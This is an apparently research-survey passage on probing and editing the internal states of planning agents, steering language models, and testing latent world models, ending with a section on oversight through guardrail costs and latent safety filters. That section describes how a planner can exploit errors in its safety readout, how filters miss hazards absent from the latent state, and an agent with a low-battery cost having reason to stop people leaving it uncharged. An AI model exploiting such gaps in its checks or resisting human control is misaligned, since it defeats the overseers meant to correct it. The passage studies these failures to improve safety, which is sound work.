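The best evidence that editing an internal representation can redirect an agent comes from agents without an explicit world model. One such agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The DRC is a recurrent network with three layers that run three times per move. It is trained model-free, meaning no part of the network learns to predict the next state as a separate task. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer.

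Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the agent plans with two variables for every square: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". Linear probes read both variables from the 32 numbers at the square far better than probes on the raw board did.

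To edit the plan, they added a probe's weight vector $w_k$ for the desired class $k$ to the memory $g$ at the square $(x, y)$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They designed levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for one of the boxes, and used 200 levels of each type. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. The edit marked the squares of the short route as "never" at every step and marked the start of the long route with the appropriate direction until the agent had used it. An edit succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The success rates, averaged over five probes, were:

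| Layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In layer 3, the result for the box's route is more convincing than the result for the agent's route, although the latter has the most impressive percentages. For the agent's route, the five random probes averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have redirected the agent in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Consistent with this, leaving out the "never" marks reduced success much more for the agent's route than for the box's. For the box's route, the random probes averaged only 4.1%, so none of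 them can have succeeded in more than about 21% of levels.

Bush and colleagues also tried edits that help the agent. In another 200 levels, the agent by default pushes a box onto a nearby target, which seals off a corridor with another box inside, so it solves none of them. It solves most of them if it has to stand still and compute for a few steps first. Adding the right direction to its memory let it solve levels without the extra time. Merely disturbing its memory is unlikely to achieve this, since the agent must still complete the rest of the puzzle. Success depended on the layer, and in layer 2, edits to the agent's planned step were highly successful, while edits to the box's planned push did no better than random ones.

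### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained DRC and found much of the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number per square. They call 59 of these path channels, because a high value on a square indicates a future move. For example, if a "box right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right.

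They first tested whether the network needs what the path channels store. At each step they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current observation, which removes only what the channel had carried over. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

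They then edited channels on 10,000 recorded moves to make the agent take a different action of their choice:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

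The top score, from editing the pooled next-action channels, is the least informative about planning because the network's output layer reads the next move from those channels, so editing them is close to editing the output. The box-movement channels are further from the output and contain the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation" because the probes give weight to correlated channels. The results for agent movement support this, but for box movement the probe did nearly as well as the channels.

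The study also explains how the network builds a plan. Its convolution weights, which combine each square with its neighbours, include patterns called plan extension kernels. These extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls produce negative values. The same kernels pass these values back along the route until it disappears and another can replace it. Competing routes suppress each other until one remains. Because the kernels encode where a move leads, Taufeeque and colleagues regard them as part of a learned transition model.

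One small experiment shows the network computing from the edited memory. In a single level, the researchers put two unfinished routes into the starting memory, one of 13 squares and the other of 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter one. Four other networks with different random seeds developed similar channels and kernels, although all of them share the DRC design.

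These results carry over to world-model agents only in part. The edits change what the agent intends to do, whereas an edit to a world model changes what the agent represents as true, and the agent must still work out what to do. The DRC also has no separate rollout, so its predictions and its choice of action share one memory. That memory is laid out like the board, so the investigator knows where to write, but the 8,192 numbers in DreamerV3's memory have no comparable layout. Finally, Bush and colleagues scored whether the agent took the requested route, which did not require an environment that had actually changed. A real wall across the short route would be a natural reference. They did add walls partway through some episodes, and the decoded plan changed to avoid them, so it would be fairly easy to compare the agent's moves after an edit with its moves after a real wall appears.

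### Writing a state or pushing an output

The near-perfect score for the next-action channels raises a more general problem. An edit can produce the desired action because the agent computes it from a new state, or because the edit pushes the output towards that action. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two in language models.

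Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. A state consists of two visible bits and one hidden bit. The visible bits depend only on which moves have occurred, but the hidden bit also depends on their order. After the model had written a state, they flipped the hidden bit in its activations, using a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written text unchanged.

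After an edit, the rule determines what the model should write next. Suppose the edit changes the hidden bit from 1 to 0. If the next move leaves the bit alone, the model should write 0, and if the move flips it, the model should write 1. An edit that only makes the model more likely to write "0" would make it write 0 in both cases.

The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. A second model, Mistral-7B, did so in 93% and 94% of cases. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and swapped the next move, the answer usually changed as the rule required. The model gave the answer for the actual move 57 and 68 percentage points more often than the answer for the alternative.

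Another control copied in an activation from a real sequence that had continued differently. Under the first set of rules, the model applied the current move in 80% of cases and reproduced the copied sequence's continuation in 20%. The edit therefore gave the model a state to compute from, and in many cases its effect lasted for several more moves.

A function vector is a steering vector made from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. On the first set of rules, adding a function vector produced the desired next state in 64.3% of new cases, not far below the rate for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the hidden bit.

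Shih and colleagues then turned to two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating from English to Spanish with Llama. They started from prompts with scrambled examples and measured how far each intervention favoured the right answer. The unit is the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones:

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
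|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations, so they worked without recreating the model's normal activation at that point. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one, whereas in Llama only the intended one worked. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, part of the effect stayed with the old label, which suggests that the vectors partly push the model towards particular words.

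This is good evidence that steering can succeed without writing a natural state, but it doesn't prove that function vectors only push the output. The two tasks have no known update rule, so Shih and colleagues could not repeat their main test on them. They chose one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there. They also edited only the last token, but the model may store the task elsewhere. Later layers might also convert the vector into a state.

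### The same test for a world-model agent

Physics can take the place of the update rule in a world model. A causal reading requires checking the predictions after an edit under several different actions, but this tests only the transition. Testing the agent's choice requires varying something else in the scene while keeping the edit the same.

Suppose an agent moves along a line and must reach a block. The block is really at position 1, and the edit sets it to 5:

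| Agent's position | Action without an edit | Action if the agent uses the edited position | Action if the edit only pushes towards "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | left | right | right |
| 8 | left | left | right |

A demonstration with the agent at 3 would look like a success under either explanation, so only the second starting position distinguishes them. A version of the copying control would take the block's activation from an episode in which the agent stood at 8 and moved left, and insert it into an episode in which the agent stands at 3. If the agent now moves right, it has combined the block's new position with its own instead of copying the earlier action.

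With LeWorldModel, the investigator can also keep the edited scene and change the goal image, so that the same edit should lead to different actions. Dreamer has no goal input, so the investigator must vary the scene instead. In TD-MPC2, running the test separately on the policy's copy of the state and on the rollouts' copy would show whether both the policy and the rollouts use the edited value or only one does.

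## Whether a reading of the model is true of the world

An agent that passes the tests above may still be wrong about its surroundings. An investigator might correctly show that the agent's latent state puts a block at position 5, and that its rollouts and actions depend on that value, when the block is really at position 3. The agent's transition model can also contain errors, which no reading of the current state would reveal.

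The following example contains both kinds of error. A ball rolls across a carpet, starting at position 2 with velocity 1 and losing a fifth of its velocity to friction at each step. The world model leaves out friction and uses the transition of the earlier toy model, $p' = p + v$ and $v' = v$. Its encoder also understates every velocity by a third, so it stores 0.67 for this ball. Training on predictions five steps ahead could produce such an encoder, because the two errors cancel after five steps.

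A probe trained on true velocities would learn to multiply the stored number by 1.5 and output 1. That is true of the ball but not of the model, whose transition moves the ball by only 0.67 per step. If an engineer writes the true velocity into the state, the predicted positions change as follows:

| Steps ahead | Real position | Prediction without the edit | Prediction with the true velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
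| 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 3.34 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 4.01 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 5.36 | 5.35 | 7.00 |

The edit makes the next prediction exact but the fifth wrong by 1.64, because the error it removed had been offsetting the missing friction.

A transition can also fit its training data and still be wrong about what actions do. For example, a driver might brake on hearing a siren, shortly before an ambulance comes into view. A world model trained on the car's camera and the driver's actions could learn to predict an ambulance whenever the car brakes. This works on recordings of that driver, but a planner using the model might avoid braking to keep ambulances away. Resani and Shi point out that prediction error on recorded data does not reveal such a mistake. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, explain when a prediction for a given action describes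 the effect of that action. The data must include the action, and either the actions in the data must be random or the state must contain every common cause of the action and the outcome.

### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it would take for a latent world model to be right about its environment. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $f$ its true transition and $\hat{f}$ the learned one. The map $r$ takes a true state to the latent state that the encoder computes from the resulting observations. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

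$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a, \qquad r(s) \neq r(s') \quad \text{whenever } s \neq s'$$

The first condition requires that encoding the situation and then predicting give the same result as letting the world take a step and then encoding. The ball model fails this condition because encoding and then predicting gives a position of 2.67 and a velocity of 0.67, while taking a real step and then encoding gives a position of 3 and a velocity of 0.54. The second condition requires that the latent state lose no information about the true state.

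A faithful model can use any coordinates that can be converted back, so an engineer cannot tell from faithfulness alone which number is the velocity. The definition is also stricter than many tasks require, since a state that omits variables irrelevant to reward, as TD-MPC2's may, is unfaithful but no worse for its task.

To measure violations of the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start an autonomous rollout from a real state, feed in the recorded actions, and compare the latent state predicted for step $H$ with the one that the encoder computes from the real observations up to that step:

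$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2\big(z_H, \hat{z}_H\big)$$

The score is a weighted average of each coordinate's R², calculated across many episodes, with more weight on coordinates that vary more. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

The reverse does not hold, because an encoder can make prediction easy by discarding information. An encoder that maps every image to the same point satisfies the first condition exactly, since both sides of the equation are that point. Its LRC is undefined because the formula would divide by zero, but an encoder that keeps only the colour of the table scores 100% if that colour differs between episodes and never changes within one. Predicting "no change" is then always right, even though the state has no information about any moving object.

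LRC therefore needs a second measurement. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train nonlinear probes to check whether the physical state can still be decoded. Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, add a retrieval test, in which the predicted state must be closer to the correct future state than to 512 others. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) addresses the problem during training by having a network infer the action from two successive latent states. If the encoder discards everything, those states contain no information about the action.

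### Noise in the transition and noise in the encoder

Before testing trained models, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave their planner a perfect world model, the real simulator, so that they could add noise to one part at a time. The task was CartPole swing-up, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

In the first condition, the latent state was the true state, and the noise was in the transition. As the noise increased, reward and LRC fell together, but linear and nonlinear decoding stayed at an R² of 1. Decoding was certain to be perfect because the probe's input was the true state, so the case shows that a probe on the current state cannot detect a fault in the transition.

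The second condition passed the true state through a fixed, invertible nonlinear network and again added noise to the transition. Linear decoding was poor even without noise, nonlinear decoding stayed at 1, and reward again followed LRC. In the third condition, the transition was exact and the encoder was noisy. LRC collapsed, but decoding stayed high and reward could also stay high. A low LRC therefore does not prove that a model is useless for control, particularly if the agent replans often.

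An engineer who knows the true value has reason to write it into the state in the first condition but not in the third. In the first, the encoder is noisy and the transition is exact, so replacing the encoder's estimate with the true value corrects the whole rollout. In the third, the noise is in the transition, and the state already contains the true value.

### Three trained models on three simple tasks

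Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, Pendulum (swinging up a pole with a fixed pivot) and Reacher (moving the tip of a two-link arm to a target). One version of each model received images and another the true physical state. They trained four copies of every version and tested them on 1,000 episodes of random but smoothly varying actions.

The follow-up study by Schmidt and colleagues measures the gap between reward and prediction in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 when they learn from images. TD-MPC2's LRC one second ahead averaged 15.5% over the three tasks, yet the agent earned between 744 and 911 of a possible 1,000 points on each. DreamerV3's LRC averaged 52.3%, with rewards between 668 and 899.

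Compensation by the policy and value networks is one possible explanation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that training on reward may permit shortcuts that work for one task without an accurate model of the dynamics. Neither explanation applies to LeWorldModel, which depends on its rollouts. On CartPole, it earned 757 points when given true states but only 151 when given images.

Part of the problem is velocity, which the probes generally decoded less accurately than position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express each decoding error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels, so 100% is about as bad as guessing. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7%. Velocity errors were between 3 and 22%, and were consistently larger in models that learned from images, probably because these models have to infer velocity from several images.

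They tested this explanation by training new image-based models that also received the true velocities. During testing, the models received them only at the start of each rollout. These are the LRC scores on CartPole ten steps ahead, with three input frames for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel:

| Model | True states | Images | Images and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
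| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Giving the models the true velocities as an extra input is the closest the study comes to writing a true value into a state, although the models trained with that input and no activations were edited. TD-MPC2 gained the most, but only briefly. In a version with one image plus the velocities, a probe could read velocity with an error of 1.8%, and LRC was 79.5% after ten steps but 5.0% after 30, so a correct velocity at the start did not keep the later predictions accurate. The same version still earned 865 points. DreamerV3's decline is harder to interpret because its velocity error hardly changed, so the true velocities may never have properly entered its state.

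LeWorldModel can also fail when no information is missing. In another experiment, it received the complete CartPole state, including velocities, transformed by an invertible network of up to three layers. It solved the task only when the network had zero or one layer.

The abstract claims that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics, which goes further than these results. LeWorldModel with true states looks like an exception, since it had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and earned 757 points. The choice of test data also favours LeWorldModel. Half of its training data came from the same random policy as the test episodes, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own increasingly skilled play and may rarely have seen such situations. That can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 both scored above 95% on the same kind of episodes when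 they received true states. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the three deterministic tasks as counterexamples to the idea that success implies an accurate model, and do not claim that every latent world model fails in this way.

Better prediction does not guarantee better control. Schmidt and colleagues trained small models on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps instead of single steps, and reached an LRC of 96 to 98% one second ahead. Their better version scored 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher, but only 232 on CartPole. Its lead over DreamerV3 was also much smaller on the retrieval test (70.7% against 52.7%) than on LRC.

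### The same action in the environment and in the model

LRC measures whether a model predicts what happens after one recorded sequence of actions. A planner needs to know how the outcome would differ between two sequences. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests this difference directly. The interventions are changes to the actions, not edits to the latent state, and each goes through three checks:

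1. A linear probe must be able to read the chosen variable, such as a robot's speed, from the latent states of real situations.
2. When two action sequences start from the same real situation, the probe must detect the difference between their real outcomes.
3. Only then does Vakalis run the same two sequences through the model and compare the predicted difference with the real one.

The checks separate a variable that the state lacks from one that the transition handles wrongly. The tasks were Cheetah, in which a two-legged robot runs, and Finger Spin, in which a finger spins a hinged object. PreJEPA, the second model, consists of a predictor on top of a frozen image encoder. All effects are measured five steps ahead, and each range covers three copies of LeWorldModel or five of PreJEPA:

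| Task and model | R² for the current value | R² for the real effect | R² for the predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | passed the check | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

On Cheetah, LeWorldModel's predicted effects were much worse than predicting that the choice of action makes no difference. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change, but the part that affects speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. This is consistent with the poor predictions, because an unrelated prediction that is $g$ times too large has an R² of about $-g^2$, or −2.9 to −6.8 here. It also shows a weakness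 of LRC, which could be high for such a model if speed accounts for little of the variation in the state.

The table's most dramatic result, on Cheetah, relies on the weakest probe, which could barely detect the real effects (R² of at most 0.20). The probe also learned from encoded images, so it may be less accurate on states that the model predicts. *Where World Models Break* (2026) raises the same concern about its own tests of LeWorldModel, so it attributes the failures to the model and the probe together. The evidence from Finger Spin is firmer because the probe detected the real effects well there. All three copies did clearly worse than the real outcomes allowed, but only one did worse than predicting no effect. PreJEPA failed differently, by predicting almost no effect.

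A model can fail in this way and still forecast accurately. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) describes an earlier comparison on Cheetah in which LeWorldModel's error in predicting physical quantities was less than half of TD-MPC2's. A running robot's speed five steps from now depends mostly on its speed now, so a model can forecast it fairly well and still be wrong about the small part that the actions control.

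A planner uses that small part to choose between candidate sequences. If an engineer writes the robot's true speed into LeWorldModel's state, every candidate sequence may start from a better value, but the predicted differences between them can remain as wrong as before. The planner would then choose the same action, or switch to a different one without good reason. Vakalis did not test edits or measure whether the gap lowers the reward.

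The earlier paper also examines whether a faulty transition would show up in a model's reward predictions. Among five released sizes of TD-MPC2, the largest had by far the worst rollouts on Cheetah and earned 0.9 points, against 91.5 for the best. Its reward-prediction error looked small but was still the highest of the five. When Vakalis scaled the reward and value errors by how much those quantities normally vary, the scaled errors ranked the models in the right order. The same model did well on other tasks, so the case is better evidence that unscaled errors can mislead than that reward predictions are uninformative.

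Running the real environment alongside the model is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a robot at work. Disagreement between separately trained copies of the model can warn of errors without the real environment. For PreJEPA, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the prediction error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. An edit that creates an unusual situation may resemble the random-action case, in which agreement between the copies is little evidence that the prediction is accurate.

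### How a variable gets into the state

Some faults begin before the transition. The ball model might not represent friction because its training data never revealed it, or because the training objective didn't require learning it. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) divides the problem into reachability (whether any training signal contains enough information to identify a variable), admission (whether a probe can recover the variable from the trained state) and assignment (which source of information the model relies on when there are several). Variables differ in how they can be identified: an object's colour is visible in every frame, an instruction shown once has to stay in memory, and friction shows only in how things move.

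Vakalis trained small world models in artificial environments with known variables. In one environment, four variables appeared in the image next to a much more conspicuous distraction. A Dreamer-style model that also had to predict one combination of the four captured little of them, with an R² of 0.10, compared with 0.77 when it had to predict all four. The number of recoverable directions matched the number of independent targets, from one to four. A single reward may therefore bring only one combination of variables into the model's state. When all four variables were plainly visible without the distraction, image reconstruction was enough for the model to capture them.

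A second experiment, which Vakalis describes as exploratory, resembles the friction case. The hidden variable determined how strongly a signal carried over from one frame to the next. A simple regression on pairs of frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81, but no probe found it in the trained model's state. Learning it would have lowered the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a network that had to predict the variable, it could be read from the state with an R² of 0.78 in one training run. The other run memorised its training episodes until Vakalis weighted the new target ten times as heavily.

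To test which source of information a model relies on, Vakalis made one variable available both in single frames and through the system's response to known inputs over time. Vakalis predicted in advance that the model would rely on the source whose removal would raise the training loss more. The model relied on the frames in both settings, even though the response worked well by itself (R² of 0.90). In a further test, close to the point where the model begins to pick up the response, nine of 20 identically configured runs learned it. An engineer therefore can't assume that a reading from one trained copy holds for another.

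Each answer affects what an engineer can do with a true value. If friction never entered the state, the engineer has nowhere to write it and could only lower the ball's velocity by hand at every step. A variable that the model takes from each frame is easy to write, but the next image will probably overwrite it. Vakalis leaves the transition out of all three questions. If a model stores the carpet's friction but doesn't use it to slow the ball, writing the correct value won't change any predicted position.

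## What access to latent states could do for oversight

A latent world-model agent predicts where an action will lead, so someone who could read the prediction might stop a harmful action in time. Three proposals build on this idea, but researchers have tested only one on robots.

| Proposal | What it needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail objective: a penalty on predicted states inside the planner | a readout that is accurate even on the states the planner seeks out | argument |
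| Latent safety filter: a check on each proposed action | a state that contains the hazard, an accurate transition and a reliable failure classifier | simulation and robot arms |
| Eliciting latent knowledge: questions answered from the state | a readout that is true to the state even where human labels are wrong | argument |

None of these uses needs a lasting edit, which helps because new observations undo many corrections. Edits are useful here mainly for testing whether a readout can be trusted.

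### Guardrail objectives

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent built from six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module is differentiable, so gradients of a cost can flow back through the whole system. The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Part of that cost is a hard-wired "intrinsic cost", and a trainable critic estimates how it will develop later. In slides from the following year, LeCun (2023) separates a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, from guardrail objectives, "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". Added to a planner like LeWorldModel's, they would give:

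$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \Big( C_{\text{task}}(\hat{z}_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat{z}_t) \Big)$$

This is attractive because the planner cannot choose a plan that the guardrail has not scored. But if engineers train $C_{\text{guard}}$ on labelled examples, it is a probe, and like any other probe it can rely on correlates of the labelled property.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) objects that LeCun's few sentences on the intrinsic cost do not describe a workable design. Some of the suggested terms work against human control. For example, an agent with a cost for low battery has a reason to stop people from leaving it uncharged. Other terms are supposed to make the agent considerate. Byrnes guesses that engineers might build these by having people rate video frames on questions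 such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, then training a network to predict the ratings. That network might give its highest rating to a scene of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the machine.

One commenter replied that the cost module would read the world model's latent variables instead of raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might help the network cope with unfamiliar scenes, but argued that it could make labelling harder. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the right label depends on which of the two the latent state represents, so the labellers would first have to work that out. The world model also keeps learning, which can change what the same numbers represent while the guardrail stays fixed.

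Another suggestion in the comments was to slow the world model's learning so that readouts and human understanding can keep up, and to train separate networks that translate states into text. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture in response to Byrnes. The exchange contains no experiments.

### How a planner finds the readout's mistakes

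Byrnes's most general objection is that the agent itself searches for inputs on which its cost model is wrong. The argument needs four premises:

1. The planner ranks plans by their predicted cost, not their real cost.
2. The predicted cost is too low for at least one harmful plan.
3. Apart from the harm, that plan does better on the task than the safe plans.
4. The search is wide enough to include it.

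Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible routes across a room, 100 of which break a vase. Going around the vase takes 5 seconds and going through it takes 2. The penalty is 1 for each second and should be 10 for breaking the vase, but the guardrail misses one of the 100 routes.

| Routes | Number | Time | Guardrail's output | Total for the planner | Real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| around the vase | 900 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
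| through it, recognised | 99 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| through it, missed | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

The readout is right about 999 of the 1,000 routes (99.9%), but the planner picks the misjudged route whenever its search includes it. A planner that compares 10 random routes has a 1% chance of including that route. The chance rises to 10% with 100 routes and 100% with all 1,000. A stronger search therefore makes the agent more dangerous even though the readout has not changed.

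The third premise fails if the quickest route also avoids the vase, in which case the mistake would do no harm. The fourth is weaker for a planner than for someone editing the state directly, because a planner can reach only states that the transition predicts for some action sequence. But an inaccurate transition adds other mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain danger zone. When the model simulated driving into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so even a perfect readout would have classified that plan as safe.

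### How a latent safety filter decides

A safety filter leaves the planner's objective alone and checks each action just before the agent executes it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one for failures that are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define, such as spilling a bag of sweets. They trained a world model on recorded robot data that included failures, then trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is negative for latent states in which the failure has already happened. From these they computed a safety value:

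$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat{z}')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\hat{z}'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The value is the lowest classifier output from the current state onward if the robot acts as safely as it can. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 for a level bag, 0.6 for a bag that has tipped too far to catch, and −1 for spilled sweets. Every action from the tipped bag leads to a spill, so its value is min(0.6, −1) = −1, even though nothing has fallen out yet.

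At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would produce. If that state's value $V$ is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest predicted value. Calculating $V$ exactly is infeasible for a state of hundreds of numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated it with reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

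In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe run, $V$ was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In a simpler task, the filter kept a car clear of an obstacle for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter that received the car's true position.

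Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. A policy trained on careless demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed on bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. They suspect that the encoder recognised the M&M bags as similar, but the transition model mispredicted how they would move. They claim no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

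This filter also needs a new value function for every new type of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) trains one value function that takes the failure as an input, so a user can specify what to avoid by providing an image while the robot is running.

### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A filter can react only to information in its input. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* that methods for safe control in latent space can produce unsafe behavior when the latent state lacks the variables that define the hazard.

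Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured the problem in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball and one block stands in a random place. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the position of the block, so that the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. They then compared three filters, each calibrated to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions:

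| What the filter reads | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planner's latent state | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| state trained with safety labels added | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The block is visible in the camera images, but the planner's latent state hardly changes when the block moves. The filter on that state still meets its 2% target, because the target is an average over all hazards and most of the misses involve the block. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall or the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced the collision rate to 7%.

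Although Mootz and colleagues tested only one environment and one world model, their best filter judges the camera image independently, without reading the planner's state. This may be good for safety, but it cannot reveal what the planner expects to happen.

The calibration also applies only to actions like those in the recorded data, which were random. A planner's proposals are not random, and Mootz and colleagues leave an error bound for them to future work, a gap that the argument about planners relies on.

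### Proposed remedies

Retraining the readout can correct its mistakes about a hazard if the latent state contains information about that hazard. It can't help when a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, because any classifier would label them the same. Even when the information is present, correcting the missed route in the vase example helps only until the planner finds another mistake in the readout. Byrnes doubts that engineers could fix such a problem case by case. None of these filter studies retrained a readout on states that a planner had found.

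Another remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions. Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next latent state and measured their disagreement $u$. Their filter treats a state as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, which they set using held-out recordings:

$$\tilde{\ell}(z, u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the scale of the penalty. Because the value function uses $\tilde{\ell}$, the filter also avoids actions that would lead to uncertain states later, which keeps the robot near its training data. In 1,000 simulated runs of a block-pulling task, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the penalty. The original filter sometimes chose unsafe replacement actions because it overestimated the value of unfamiliar ones. This is experimental evidence that optimising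 against a learned value function can exploit that function's errors, although the optimiser here was the filter's own backup policy.

With the penalty, however, unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%, and the filter intervened in about 38% of cases instead of 7%. Training the model and filter on successful runs alone, so that every failure counts as unfamiliar, helped much less and left a failure rate of 28%. Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The version with the penalty again failed less often than the original.

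Disagreement is no help if all the networks make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, let a simulated car drive onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks continued to agree, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. The larger the recent errors, the larger the radius $q$ within which their filter looks for the most dangerous state:

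$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

This version steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then compared it with three other filters in 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, this filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but fast enough for the robot.

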